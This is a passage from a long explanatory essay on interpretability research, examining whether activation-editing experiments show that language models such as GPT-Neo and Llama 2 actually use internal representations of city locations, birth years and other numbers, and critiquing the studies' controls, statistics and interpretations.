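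Chen and colleagues repeated the descent run 100 times with different random seeds. Accuracy rose by 0.0019 on average and top-5 accuracy by 0.0033, with p-values close to zero. They conclude that this strengthens the case for a causal effect. A p-value close to zero means that average gains this large would be very unlikely if the true average gain were zero. It does not measure the gain's size, and with enough repetitions even a trivial gain becomes statistically significant.

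An accuracy gain of 0.0018 is 18 more correct answers per 10,000 cities. If the other logits stay the same, a rise of 0.0118 multiplies the odds of the correct token by about 1.01, and a fall of 9.25 divides them by about 10,000. The argument that GPT-Neo uses its coordinates when it names a country therefore depends almost entirely on the damage done by ascent.

### Was the model already near its ceiling?

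Chen and colleagues suggest that descent had so little effect because GPT-Neo "was already close to its optimal capacity". On this view, better spatial information could barely improve its predictions, but removing that information made them much worse.

Their own results make this hard to accept as it stands. Accuracy fell by 0.4959 to nearly zero, so it must have started at around 0.50, and top-5 accuracy at around 0.70. Before the intervention, GPT-Neo therefore got about half the cities wrong, and for about three in ten cities the right country was not among its five most likely tokens. Moving the reading for every city towards its true location fixed almost none of these errors.

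A narrower version of the explanation might still hold, in which GPT-Neo already represents the locations of many of these cities well and goes wrong at a later step. For an American city, for example, it may continue with "the" when the scored answer is "United". Better coordinates would not help in such cases. Sorting the cities by how far the probe misplaced them before the edit could test this. If GPT-Neo relies on the coordinates, the cities that started thousands of kilometres off should gain the most from descent.

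The probe may also have limited the gain. It was trained on activations averaged over a whole prompt about latitude and longitude, but the edit changed a single token in a different prompt. Its prediction at that token may be wrong because the activations there have a different average, even if the model represents the city's location correctly. Descent would then correct an error that exists only in the probe's prediction.

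### Damage from an oversized edit

Ascent may have lowered accuracy because 80 steps pushed the activation far outside the range the model produces on ordinary text. Later layers have never received such an input and could fail on it whether or not they use coordinates.

Even much smaller edits can push activations outside their normal range. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three common ways of editing activations and found that all of them produced activations that differed from natural ones. They point out that this can be harmless, because later layers may ignore the unusual part of the activation. It becomes a problem when the unusual part triggers computations the model does not normally perform.

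The best evidence on gradient edits comes from a grammar task. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) edited the representation of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural in BERT, an older language model. They then measured how often BERT chose the right verb form. Using separate probes trained on different data, they scored each edit on completeness (how fully it changed the target property) and selectivity (how little it changed another property). The other property was whether a second noun in the sentence, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys", was singular or plural.

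The gradient edits could change each entry of the activation by no more than a fixed amount. At the limit that best balanced completeness and selectivity, one gradient method scored 0.89 for completeness but only 0.40 for selectivity. A linear method scored 1.00 and 0.72. With a higher limit, the gradient edits were almost perfectly complete but much less selective, and they lowered BERT's accuracy the most.

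The edits to GPT-Neo had no such limit. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023), which uses the same kind of gradient edit, recommends limiting the size of the edit and testing how much damage it does. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that powerful edits of this kind make it hard to tell whether a change in behaviour comes from the target property or from collateral damage.

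### Controls that would separate the explanations

The clearest way to separate the two explanations is to add a random vector, the same length as the ascent edit, to the same token at the same layer. If accuracy also fell to nearly zero, the size of the edit would be enough to explain the result. Chen and colleagues reported a random-noise control only for the classifier test, so the largest effect in their paper has no random control.

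A stricter control would run ascent on a probe for something irrelevant, such as the number of letters in the city's name. Random directions are often less disruptive than directions along which a model's activations normally vary, so the coordinate probe could have a larger effect than random vectors even if it had nothing to do with geography.

The model's errors after an edit can also help show whether it uses the coordinates. If GPT-Neo uses them, moving Tokyo to the location of Buenos Aires should make "Argentina" more likely as the next word. Damage to the activation alone would give no reason to expect "Argentina" in particular. The edit can also stop when the coordinates reach those of Buenos Aires. Chen and colleagues describe the Tokyo edit for the classifier but give no next-word result for it.

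Another useful measurement is the accuracy when the reading is, say, 2,000 km off. That error would put most cities in the wrong country, but the reading would still correspond to a real place.

They also list as future work testing how the edit affects tasks unrelated to geography, which would help show whether it damages the model more generally. If 80 steps of ascent also stopped GPT-Neo from completing a sentence about a city's football club, the case for a specifically spatial effect would be much weaker.

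An experimenter can also check directly whether an edited activation is still normal. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The edited activations were 0.91 to 1.10 times their original length, which is within the typical range of 0.90 to 1.11 for the ratio of lengths between different unedited prompts. Their cosine similarity to the original activations stayed above 0.99.

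Passing this check would rule out the crudest kind of damage, but it would not prove that an edit works through the model's normal mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary prompt in the test set but could respond to edited activations. On one of the two tasks, successful edits (those that produced the expected answer) that worked through a planted pathway were no further from natural activations than other successful edits, and if anything were closer. The problem may be rare in practice, since at most 0.8% of successful edits in the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models depended on neurons being active outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of one kind of successful edit did.

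### Williams's objection

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, raises a different kind of problem. Even if a well-controlled version of the experiment showed that GPT-Neo depends on the direction the probe found, it would still be unclear whether that direction represents places in the world or patterns in text about places. Williams's *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) sets out what it would take to settle this.

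A structural correspondence is a mapping between two sets that preserves the relations among their members. City activations correspond structurally to geography if cities that are close on Earth also have activations that are close along the probe directions. Such correspondences are easy to find, and many mean nothing. Williams gives the example of a frog whose neural activity happens to mirror the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. The frog does not represent the asteroids, because the match has no effect on anything the frog does.

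A correspondence supports a claim of representation only if the system exploits it, which in Williams's account takes two conditions:

- **Causal sensitivity:** later processing has to respond to the internal structure. If the shades of a person's neurons happened to match something in the environment, this would not count, because nothing in the brain responds to the shade of a neuron.
- **Success relevance:** the system has to do better at its task because the internal structure matches the external one.

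Editing experiments are relevant to both conditions. Williams considers the GPT-Neo test a step in the right direction but has two objections to it.

He first objects to how the test measures success. In his view, a trained system's task depends on what its training rewarded. GPT-Neo and DeBERTa learned only to predict text, so an answer is successful if it is a probable continuation, whether or not it is true. He imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would then be wrong about Poland but still correctly predict what people write. Chen and colleagues scored GPT-Neo against the true country. A chatbot further trained on human ratings of its answers could fairly be scored on truth, because the raters reward accurate answers.

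The second objection is that the experiment tested only one structure. The names of neighbouring cities and their countries tend to appear in the same documents, so an edit that disrupts the match with real space may also disrupt the match with these patterns in text. Williams therefore proposes adjusting the activations in two ways, once to fit the real-world structure better and once to fit the statistical structure of the text. The structure the model uses should be the one whose improvement helps it predict text more and whose disruption harms its predictions more. The two structures can differ, since Sydney, for example, probably appears with Australia more often than Canberra, the capital, does.

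The second structure can be measured for GPT-Neo because it was trained on the Pile, a public text collection. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, counted how often pairs of names and words appeared in the same document. They tested a rule that always chose the answer found most often alongside the subject of the question. When the choice was limited to words that were correct answers to some question of the same type, the rule got about 60% of facts right, matching GPT-J, a larger model trained on the same data. GPT-J also made errors that fit the counts. For example, it placed Were Ilu, a town in Ethiopia, in Israel, and the town's name appeared with "Israel" in 254 documents but with "Ethiopia" in only 129.

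### What Chen and colleagues could reply

The objection about scoring only slightly weakens their main result. For most well-known cities, the true country is also the most probable next word, so a drop of 9.25 in its logit is a large loss by either standard, provided that the drop is not just a by-product of the size of the edit. The two standards differ mainly for obscure places and common misconceptions, and scoring the model on real sentences about cities would remove the problem.

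The objection about rival structures is more serious, but Williams himself leaves room for an answer. He accepts that a model trained purely on next-word prediction might represent real geography as an intermediate step. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) also argues that training on text alone may, in limited domains, produce internal states that are about the world. Geography is a good candidate because a map of the world compactly summarises a great deal of text. A model with such a map could predict a town's country even if the two names rarely appear near each other.

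*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* takes the opposite view, arguing that features in models trained only on text represent co-occurrence statistics, and that further training directs them towards human beliefs rather than the world itself.

Chen and colleagues could use towns like Were Ilu, where the location and the document counts point to different countries, to test their view. If GPT-Neo uses a map, then moving such a town's activation towards its true coordinates should improve the model's predictions of real text about the town, and by more than an equally large edit based on the document counts. Their existing results are not encouraging, because moving cities towards their true coordinates barely improved GPT-Neo's answers.

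## Shifting birth years and other numbers along a learned direction

A question with a numerical answer tests whether a model uses a representation more sensitively than a question about a city's country. The city's represented location can shift hundreds of kilometres and still be in the same country. If a model uses the birth year represented at a person's name, the stated year should shift slightly after a small change to that representation, and shift more as the change grows. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, tested this for years, populations, elevations and coordinates in the open models Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B.

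### Finding directions with partial least squares

Heinzerling and Inui took people and places from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each property, they sampled 1,000 popular names and asked the model for the value, as in "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They then fit a regression to predict the model's answer, even when it was wrong, from the residual stream at the last token of the name. Gurnee and Tegmark had trained their probes on the true values instead.

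Partial least squares regression looks for a few directions along which the activations vary together with the answers. Let X be the table of activations, with one row per name, and y the column of answers, both with their averages subtracted. For a single property, the method works as follows:

1. For each entry of the activation, compute how strongly it rises and falls with the answers. Together these numbers, scaled to length 1, form the first direction, w₁ = Xᵀy/|Xᵀy|.
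2. Project every activation onto w₁, which gives each name a score, and predict y from the scores.
3. Subtract from X and y whatever the scores already account for.
4. Repeat with what remains to find the next direction, and stop after k directions.

Suppose four people have the birth years 1900, 1920, 1940 and 1960, and the activation has only two entries. The first entry is −3, −1, 1 and 3 for the four people, and the second is 10, −10, −10 and 10. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variance, would pick the second entry, even though it has no linear relation to the years. Multiplying the second entry by the centred years (−30, −10, 10 and 30) and summing gives 0, while the same sum for the first entry is 200. The first partial least squares direction therefore lies entirely along the first entry.

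The method is closely related to the ridge probe, whose weights also point along Xᵀy when the penalty is extremely heavy. If a property has only two values, Xᵀy is the difference between the two groups' average activations. That kind of vector steered tool use far better than a probe's weights did.

In Llama 2 13B, seven directions predicted the model's stated birth years with an R² of 0.91. In all four models, two to six directions were enough to reach 95% of the best R² for each property. Gurnee and Tegmark had needed 50 to 100 principal components. When Heinzerling and Inui shuffled the answers among the names or replaced the activations with random ones, they found no predictive directions.

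### Adding a direction at a name

Heinzerling and Inui tested 100 new names per property. They steered along one direction u at a time by adding αu to the activation, and recorded the number the model then output. For each direction, they tried 80 values of α over a range chosen to cover the values that the training names naturally take along u.

The location of the edit came from a coarse search on birth years in Llama 2 7B alone, and the same setting was used for every property and model. The edit is centred on the layer 30% of the way through the model and extends two layers either side. It covers the last token of the name, up to two tokens before it and one after it. It spans several layers because later layers can partly undo an edit to a single one.

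The strongest of these edits are probably larger than the range suggests. Each edit adds α to the existing value, so the strongest moves a person already at the top of the birth-year direction to about twice the highest natural value. If the vector is also added separately at each of the five layers, the additions accumulate in the residual stream, and the total shift could reach 5αu.

Heinzerling and Inui measured the effect of the edits with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the edit strengths α with the order of the numbers the model states. The correlation is 1 if the stated number always rises with α and −1 if it always falls. It ignores the size of the changes, so an answer that shifts by one year per step can score as high as one that shifts by ten.

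### Karl Popper's birth year

The unedited Llama 2 13B correctly gives the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. Heinzerling and Inui edited the model's representation of his name along each of the top six birth-year directions, one at a time. The table shows the answers for three of them, with α rescaled so that 1 is the strongest edit.

| Edit strength | First direction | Fifth direction | Sixth direction |
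|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 | 1906 |
| −0.4 | 1619 | 1882 | 1901 |
| −0.1 | 1887 | 1882 | 1902 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1929 | 1902 |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1957 | 1902 |
| 0.6 | 1932 | 1968 | 1929 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 | 1929 |
| Rank correlation | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.39 |

The fifth direction gives the cleanest sequence of birth years, although the regression ranks four others above it. At full strength it makes the model give Popper's birth year as 2012, 18 years after his death. The first direction varies most closely with the model's answers, but its effects are more erratic. It moves Popper's birth year back to 1619 at a moderate strength but only to 1815 at full strength, though its rank correlation is still 0.91. Its effects may be erratic because it also picks up attributes associated with birth year, such as profession or nationality, which later layers may not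 use when they produce a date.

The response to the fifth direction is also lopsided, since the stated year moves forward by 110 years but back by only 22. The averages for 100 people in Llama 2 13B are similarly lopsided. The plotted change stays under 25 years in the negative direction, while the scale on the positive side extends to 150.

Population answers jump much further. For Zittau, a German town, the unedited model gives a population of 40,000. An edit at a tenth of the full strength raises this to 10 million, and stronger edits raise it to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the answers settle on numbers that are common in the training text, such as the populations of China and the world. Edits in the other direction gradually lower the answer to 12,000. The answers rise and fall with the edit, but the increases are far too large to be plausible for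 a town.

### Results for years, places and other numbers

The next table gives the best R² of the regression in Llama 2 13B for each property in the main test, along with the average rank correlation between edit strength and the number in the model's answer. The last column gives the highest correlation obtained with any other property's direction on the same questions.

| Property | R², 13B | Own direction, 7B | Own direction, 13B | Best other direction, 13B |
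|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.77 (start of career) |
| Death year | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.74 (start of career) |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.69 (population) |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 (area) |
| Population | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 (death year) |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.70 (area) |

Answers about years follow the edit well in both models. The score for the year a person's career began reached 0.90 in the larger model. Heinzerling and Inui added this property for a later comparison.

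Elevation has the highest correlation in the table, even though the regression predicts it worst. A direction that predicts elevation poorly can therefore still move the stated elevation up and down in order. This would make sense if the direction carried a general tendency towards larger numbers.

The 0.76 for latitude looks respectable, but the plotted changes in Llama 2 13B run from about −200 to 600 degrees, and two latitudes can differ by at most 180. For longitude, the scale reaches 14,000 degrees. At least some answers were therefore no longer valid coordinates, and a few huge numbers could dominate the averages. In Mistral 7B, the plotted changes in latitude stay within about 4 degrees either way, which is a small effect for edits meant to span the natural variation. In Falcon 7B, the changes stay within about 40 degrees for both coordinates.

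Longitude wraps around at 180 degrees, so no single straight direction can keep every place in order. Heinzerling and Inui acknowledge this but say that longitude is locally ordered almost everywhere.

The choice of where to edit may have weakened some results. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* steered concepts such as Paris in five Qwen3 models of different sizes. The share of concepts that passed all the paper's tests ranged from 0.25 to 0.88 with one hand-picked layer and strength, and from 0.71 to 1.00 when the layer and strength were chosen on separate concepts. Heinzerling and Inui chose their setting on birth years in one model, so that setting may work less well for longitude.

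### How far an edit for one property shifts another

Heinzerling and Inui also added each property's direction while asking the model about the other properties. For example, they added the birth-year direction to the model's activations for a town's name and asked for the town's latitude. They used nine properties, including area, founding year and the start of a career.

A person born 50 years later should also die later, so it is reasonable that the birth-year direction also shifted death years in Llama 2 13B, with a correlation of 0.66. But in Llama 2 7B, the birth-year direction also shifted the stated latitudes of towns, which have no birth year. The correlation was 0.62, nearly the same as the 0.63 for the latitude direction itself. In Llama 2 13B, the area direction shifted longitudes with a higher correlation than the longitude direction did.

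All 72 off-target averages in each Llama model are positive. Heinzerling and Inui point out that higher places tend to have fewer people, so shifting toward larger values along the population direction should lower the stated elevation, if it affects elevation at all. Instead, the stated elevation rose, with a correlation of 0.67 in Llama 2 13B. That fits a direction for larger numbers in general, assuming that the averages keep the sign of each correlation.

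Heinzerling and Inui report an average on-target correlation of 0.65 in the smaller model, compared with 0.53 for off-target properties. In the larger model, the averages are 0.85 and 0.58. They suggest that the smaller model represents numbers with a shared set of directions for small and large values, while the larger one also has directions for particular properties.

But the nine on-target values they print for Llama 2 13B average 0.74, not 0.85. With 0.74, the gap between on-target and off-target effects is about 0.16 in the larger model and 0.13 in the smaller one, so the contrast between the models largely disappears.

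The experiment had no matched control with random directions. The signed correlations should average about zero over many random directions, since a vector and its opposite are equally likely, but a single random direction could still raise most numbers together. Comparing properties only partly makes up for the missing control, because each property's direction has its own range of edit strengths.

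*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows why steering vectors should be compared at equal length. It tested a steering vector for one task against other vectors rescaled to the same length. In a Llama model, the other vectors had almost no effect or a negative one. In a second model, the vector for the task had an effect of 0.544 on the paper's measure, less than the 0.665 from a vector built for a different task.

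### Comparing two people or two places

Heinzerling and Inui left open whether a model's answers to questions such as "Who was born earlier, Albert Einstein or Karl Popper?" depend on where the two names lie along a birth-year direction. They and three colleagues studied this question in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka et al., 2024). They asked Llama 3 8B yes-or-no questions about pairs of names, covering birth years, death years and latitudes, and repeated the birth-year test on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. All three models had been trained to follow instructions.

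They first checked whether the model could state each value and whether it could compare two of them. They tried ten wordings for each task, and these are the accuracies for the best wording in Llama 3 8B. A stated latitude counted as correct if it matched the true one to the whole degree.

| Property | Stating the value | Comparing two names |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 72.3% | 75.6% |
| Death year | 67.0% | 74.8% |
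| Latitude | 72.0% | 56.0% |

The comparison questions used only names whose values the model had stated correctly. Llama 3 could therefore give the latitude of each place, but it did little better than chance at deciding which of two places was further north. Some pairs may have been too close to separate, but the result suggests that a model can state a coordinate without being able to use it in a comparison.

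El-Shangiti and colleagues then applied partial least squares to the activations at the last token of each name in the comparison question. With five directions, the R² exceeded 0.8 for all three properties. They scaled the first direction to length 1, multiplied it by a chosen strength, and added it at the last token of the second name, leaving the first name unchanged. For example, if the edit makes Messi's birth year later, an answer of "No" to "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" should become "Yes".

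El-Shangiti and colleagues measure the share of answers that change after the edit and plot it layer by layer alongside the share for a random vector. For birth and death years, the learned direction changed clearly more answers than the random vector did. For latitude the gap was smaller, and they write that the direction may not be significant for this property. They connect this with the model's nearly random answers. If the model knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, an accuracy of 56% would mean that it knew about 12% of them and that roughly four in five of its correct answers were lucky guesses. An edit to latitude would then have few real comparisons to disrupt.

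The edits worked only in about the first half of the layers. In Mistral 7B, the effect peaked around layer 11 and vanished by layer 16 of 32. In Qwen2.5 7B, it had two peaks of similar height, near layers 3 and 12, and ended around layer 16 of 28. This pattern would be expected if the relevant information from a name has moved to later tokens by the middle of the model, so that changing the name's activation after that has no effect.

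El-Shangiti and colleagues don't report accuracy after the edit. They had filtered out the names that the model compared incorrectly, and on questions that the model originally answered correctly, accuracy falls by exactly the share of answers that change. Changes in the expected direction would be stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy alone. Moving the second person's birth year later should change "No" to "Yes" and leave every "Yes" alone. If half the correct answers are "No", an edit that only shifts the year can change at most half of the answers. Changes from "Yes" to "No" would point to general disruption, and counting the two kinds of change separately would be an easy way to check for this.

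All ten birth-year prompts ask in some form whether the first person is older, and all ten latitude prompts ask whether the first place is further north. A vector that simply made "Yes" more likely would therefore have the same effect on the birth-year prompts as one that made the second person younger. Asking whether the first person is *younger* would separate the two, because it should reverse the effect of a changed birth year but not the effect of a bias towards "Yes".

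El-Shangiti and colleagues don't specify whether the random vector was as long as the learned one. They also list as a weakness that they did not test how much the results depend on the strength of the edit. The same strength can produce a relatively larger edit in one model than in another. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, adding a vector with the same raw multiplier shifted the activation by 12% of its length in one Qwen3 model and by 27% in another.

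The results for Qwen2.5 7B need particular caution because its accuracy on the birth-year comparisons ranged from 3.84% to 58.1% depending on the wording. Guessing between the two permitted words would give about 50%, so with some wordings the model must usually have replied with something other than the requested word. A changed answer from this model could therefore be only a change in format.

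### Later edits of years and coordinates

Little direct work has followed. The main later test appears to be Modell's 2026 study, in which he steered release years in Llama-2-7B. He chose 1,400 songs, films and books from outside his training data, 200 from each decade, and edited the activations at the last token of each title. He tried to move the release date to each year between 1950 and 2020 at each of the 32 layers. His steering vectors lie along a curve through activation space instead of a straight direction.

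Modell counted an edit as successful to the extent that the model gave a year within two years of the target. This measure is much stricter than rank correlation, because a general push towards later dates could not produce 1963 for one edit and 1987 for another. Success peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's own decade, fell sharply after layer 15 and matched the unedited model's level from layer 20 onwards. It also depended heavily on the target year. Edits towards the 1950s made the model less likely to complete the sentence with any year, while edits towards other targets barely changed that likelihood.

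The experiment has no control that adds a random vector of equal size, and it scales every vector by the same deliberately large multiplier, 100. The missing control matters less here than it does for a drop in accuracy, because damage to the model is unlikely to make it output a specified year.

Modell fitted the same kind of probe to the coordinates of places in the United States but steered only the dates. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* read latitude and longitude from all 17 models it tested, including four from the Llama family, but did not edit them either. Its vector for Paris came from the difference between sentences about Paris and neutral sentences, so steering with it tests whether a model can be pushed towards a city's name and associations.

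Other spatial steering experiments concern positions given in the prompt. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) shifted the relative positions of objects in short described scenes, and the model then named the intended relation in 74.3% of cases. That is a respectable result for reasoning about a scene, but the task doesn't require the model to recall locations on a map.

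No published study since El-Shangiti and colleagues appears to have shifted a latitude or longitude direction in a Llama-type model. No published study appears to have removed such a direction and measured the effect on answers about places, or to have removed a birth-year direction. Students and forum writers may have tried these edits without publishing them, and null results are the most likely to have gone unreported. Almost all the evidence on learned directions for years and coordinates therefore comes from adding them, which does not show whether the model depends on them.

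### A year, or a larger number?

The rank correlations of Heinzerling and Inui cannot distinguish between two explanations of why Llama 2's answer for Popper's birth year rises as the edit grows. The model may store his birth year at the tokens of his name and retrieve it when asked. Or the edit may add a general sense of "large" or "recent", which later layers turn into whatever kind of number the question calls for.

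The results of the search for where to apply the edit suggest that the vector may make later layers favour later dates instead of changing a stored birth year. Editing the last token of the person's name, between 20% and 40% of the way through Llama 2 7B, gave a correlation of 0.99 between edit strength and stated year. Editing the question mark at the very start of the layers gave 0.97, although at that point the question mark can hold little or nothing about the person, and so hardly any birth year to change. A vector that makes later layers favour later dates would have this effect from almost any token.

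Together with the spillover between unrelated properties, this makes it likely that much of the ordered response is general. But it is probably not all general. In Llama 2 13B, the birth-year direction moved birth years with a correlation of 0.84, but elevations with only 0.42 and populations with 0.36. For five of the six properties in the main test, the property's own direction did better than any other, although by only 0.02 for population. Each direction seems to combine a component shared by many kinds of number with a smaller one specific to its property.

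Several easy tests could measure the two components. One is to ask the edited model a second question about the same person. After an edit meant to make Popper 30 years younger, the model should give a later year for his doctorate, but not a larger number of books or a greater height. Another is to remove the shared component, for example by subtracting from the birth-year direction whatever it has in common with the directions for population, area and elevation, and then repeat the edit. If the stated years still moved in order while the heights of mountains did not change, the case for a specific year variable would be much stronger.

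Measuring the size of the response would also help, because the regression predicts how many years a given edit should add, and the experimenter can compare that prediction with the change in the stated year. Heinzerling and Inui raise the related question of whether an edit that adds 100 years to a birth year would add 100 metres to an elevation or a proportionate amount, perhaps 1,000. A shared sense of scale would predict the proportionate change.

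Modell's results are better evidence for a specific year, because the model often has to arrive at a particular date. He edited the title and left the end of the sentence alone, so later tokens must have picked up the information from the title. That information may still be a year in general and not the song's release date. If so, the same edit would shift the model's answer about the singer's birth year by about as much.

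## Swapping one attribute of a city for another city's

Heinzerling and Inui found that steering along a direction for one property often changed a model's answers about another. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this spillover directly in *RAVEL*, a benchmark for methods that locate facts inside language models. They tested whether they could change one attribute of a city in Llama-2-7B without changing the others. Their method copied part of one city's activation into another's instead of adding a multiple of a direction.

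RAVEL lists six attributes for each of 3,552 cities: country, continent, latitude, longitude, language and time zone. Huang and colleagues kept 800 cities and 90 prompt wordings that the model handled well, and it answered 97.1% of the resulting questions correctly. A latitude or longitude counted as correct if it was within 2 degrees of the true value.

Some prompts are ordinary sentences, and others imitate a data file with one city's value filled in and the next left blank. One sample prompt gives Rio de Janeiro's latitude as 23, although the city lies 23 degrees south of the equator. If the model copies this format and drops the minus sign, its answers for Tokyo (35.7) and Buenos Aires (−34.6) will be almost the same, and a swap between the two will test very little.

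### One swap, step by step

The operation is an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the activation for one input with the corresponding part from another input. To give Paris the country of Tokyo, the experimenter does the following:

1. Run the model on a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city" and save the residual stream at the last token of "Tokyo", at layer 16 of 32.
2. Run the model on a prompt that asks for the country of Paris, and stop at the last token of "Paris" at the same layer.
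3. Overwrite the part of this activation that is supposed to hold the country with the same part of Tokyo's activation.
4. Let the remaining layers run and read the answer, which should now be "Japan".
5. Make the same swap in a prompt that asks which language people in Paris speak. The answer should still be "French".

Let the columns of Q be k directions of length 1, all at right angles to one another. The edited activation is then

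h′ = h_Paris + QQᵀ(h_Tokyo − h_Paris)

QQᵀ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the directions in Q, so the rest of the Paris activation stays the same. With a single direction q, this is a steering edit of strength q·(h_Tokyo − h_Paris). The two cities' activations set the strength, so the experimenter does not choose it. Because the new values along Q come from a real city, the model produces them on ordinary text, but it may not produce them in combination with the rest of the Paris activation.

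Huang and colleagues score each method in two ways. The cause score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the second city's value for the target attribute. The isolation score is the share after which the model still gives the first city's value for a different attribute, averaged over the other five. The overall score is the mean of the two.

An edit that does nothing would score close to 0 for cause and close to 100 for isolation, or about 50 overall. Its cause score for coordinates could be somewhat above 0, because many pairs of cities lie within 2 degrees of each other unless the test excludes them. The most common latitudes in the dataset are 41, 37, 47, 36 and 35. The published tables have no row for an unedited model.

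### Ways of choosing what to swap

The methods differ in how they choose the part of the activation to copy:

- **Principal components** are the directions of greatest variance, and a classifier picks the ones that help to predict the attribute.
- **Sparse autoencoders** are networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary of learned features, here 16,384. A classifier again picks the relevant features. The rewriting is imperfect, so it can alter the activation even before the swap.
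- **Probe-based subspaces** are sets of directions whose deletion leaves a linear classifier unable to predict the attribute.
- **Masks** select individual entries of the residual stream. Training adjusts the mask until swapping those entries produces the second city's answer.
- **Distributed alignment search** does the same with directions in place of entries. Gradient descent adjusts Q until the swap produces the second city's answer, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

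Masks and distributed alignment search also have multi-task versions, which add a penalty when the swap changes another attribute. The table shows the scores, in percent, for cities left out of training.

| Method | Latitude, cause | Latitude, isolation | Longitude, cause | Longitude, isolation | Overall, all six attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 44.2 | 32.7 | 35.4 | 39.3 | 38.7 |
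| Sparse autoencoder | 17.4 | 92.1 | 21.2 | 93.3 | 52.8 |
| Probe-based subspace | 48.2 | 58.1 | 54.0 | 38.2 | 48.9 |
| Mask | 59.8 | 45.1 | 57.0 | 44.9 | 56.8 |
| Alignment search | 63.2 | 52.7 | 56.6 | 50.3 | 62.1 |
| Mask, multi-task | 55.2 | 59.1 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 61.8 |
| Alignment search, multi-task | 47.6 | 91.4 | 46.0 | 93.1 | 73.4 |

Principal components and probe-based subspaces scored no better than the 50 points a method gets for leaving the model unchanged, and the sparse autoencoder scored barely higher. The methods trained on the results of swaps did best, as one would expect, since the benchmark scores them on the same kind of swap.

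The probe-based result is weak evidence about the probe directions of Gurnee and Tegmark. Their regression placed cities on a continuous scale, whereas the probes here were classifiers, which treat each answer as a separate category. For attributes with many possible answers, such as numbers, Huang and colleagues used only the first token. In Llama-2 that token is a single digit, so the classifier must group 3° with 35°, which makes it poorly suited to finding a direction that runs from south to north. On new cities, a linear classifier at layer 7 got the continent right 96% of the time and the country 78%, but the latitude only 18% and the longitude 13%.

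The methods can also swap a large part of the activation space. Multi-task alignment search scored well with about 4% of the 4,096 dimensions, but 512 or 2,048 dimensions worked better for most attributes. Replacing half of the space is a much less targeted edit than moving along one of the few partial least squares directions that Heinzerling and Inui used.

### What happened to latitude and longitude

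The next table breaks down the results of the best method, multi-task alignment search, by attribute. "New prompts" means familiar cities in wordings that were not in the training data.

| Attribute | Cause, new cities | Isolation, new cities | Cause, new prompts | Isolation, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 69.2 | 92.1 | 64.9 | 86.6 |
| Time zone | 62.4 | 92.9 | 57.5 | 90.0 |
| Country | 65.6 | 82.7 | 70.7 | 70.5 |
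| Language | 51.7 | 86.4 | 20.0 | 90.3 |
| Latitude | 47.6 | 91.4 | 57.0 | 88.0 |
| Longitude | 46.0 | 93.1 | 62.0 | 89.8 |

Swapping a coordinate worked a little less than half the time on cities not used in the search. I count this as a success because the swap had to carry over a specific number to within 2 degrees. The successful swaps show that the model's answer depends on information at the city's name in layer 16, at least for those cities. The failures are harder to interpret because the search may have found only part of the representation, or later tokens may already have copied the coordinate before layer 16.

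The high isolation scores for the coordinates don't rule out a serious failure, because isolation is an average over five other attributes. If a latitude swap never affected country, continent, language or time zone but changed the longitude in 43% of cases, the isolation score would still be 91.4, even though the longitude would have changed almost as often as the latitude.

Huang and colleagues checked how often intervening on the subspace found for one attribute also changed each of the others. Latitude and longitude were especially hard to separate, as were country and language. The multi-task penalty did not fix either pair, and all five supervised methods had the same difficulty despite their different training objectives. The example of moving Paris to Japan while keeping its language French is therefore one of the hardest cases in the benchmark.

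Other attributes were easier to separate. Without the penalty, a swap aimed at the continent changed the time zone 62% of the time, partly because most time zones in the data begin with the name of a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai". With the penalty, such side effects were small. The search could also separate language from continent.

Separation improved with depth. For the country subspace, the cause score was already fairly high at layer 8, while isolation rose from 0.5 there to 0.8 at layer 16. Before layer 8, the subspaces did not work on new cities. One reading is that the early layers hold something close to the city's identity, and the middle layers turn it into separate facts.

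RAVEL also tests representations of time. For Nobel laureates, the same search tried to swap birth years and prize years at layer 7. On new people, it produced the second laureate's birth year in 2.0% of swaps and the prize year in 4.0%. With familiar people and new wordings, the figures were 12.3% and 27.4%. Heinzerling and Inui had shifted birth years fairly easily in the same model, but they only checked whether the years moved in the right order. A RAVEL swap has to produce the exact year, and Huang and colleagues mention no tolerance for years like the one for coordinates, so a subspace that carried only the right decade would score close to 0.

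### Later studies leave out the coordinates

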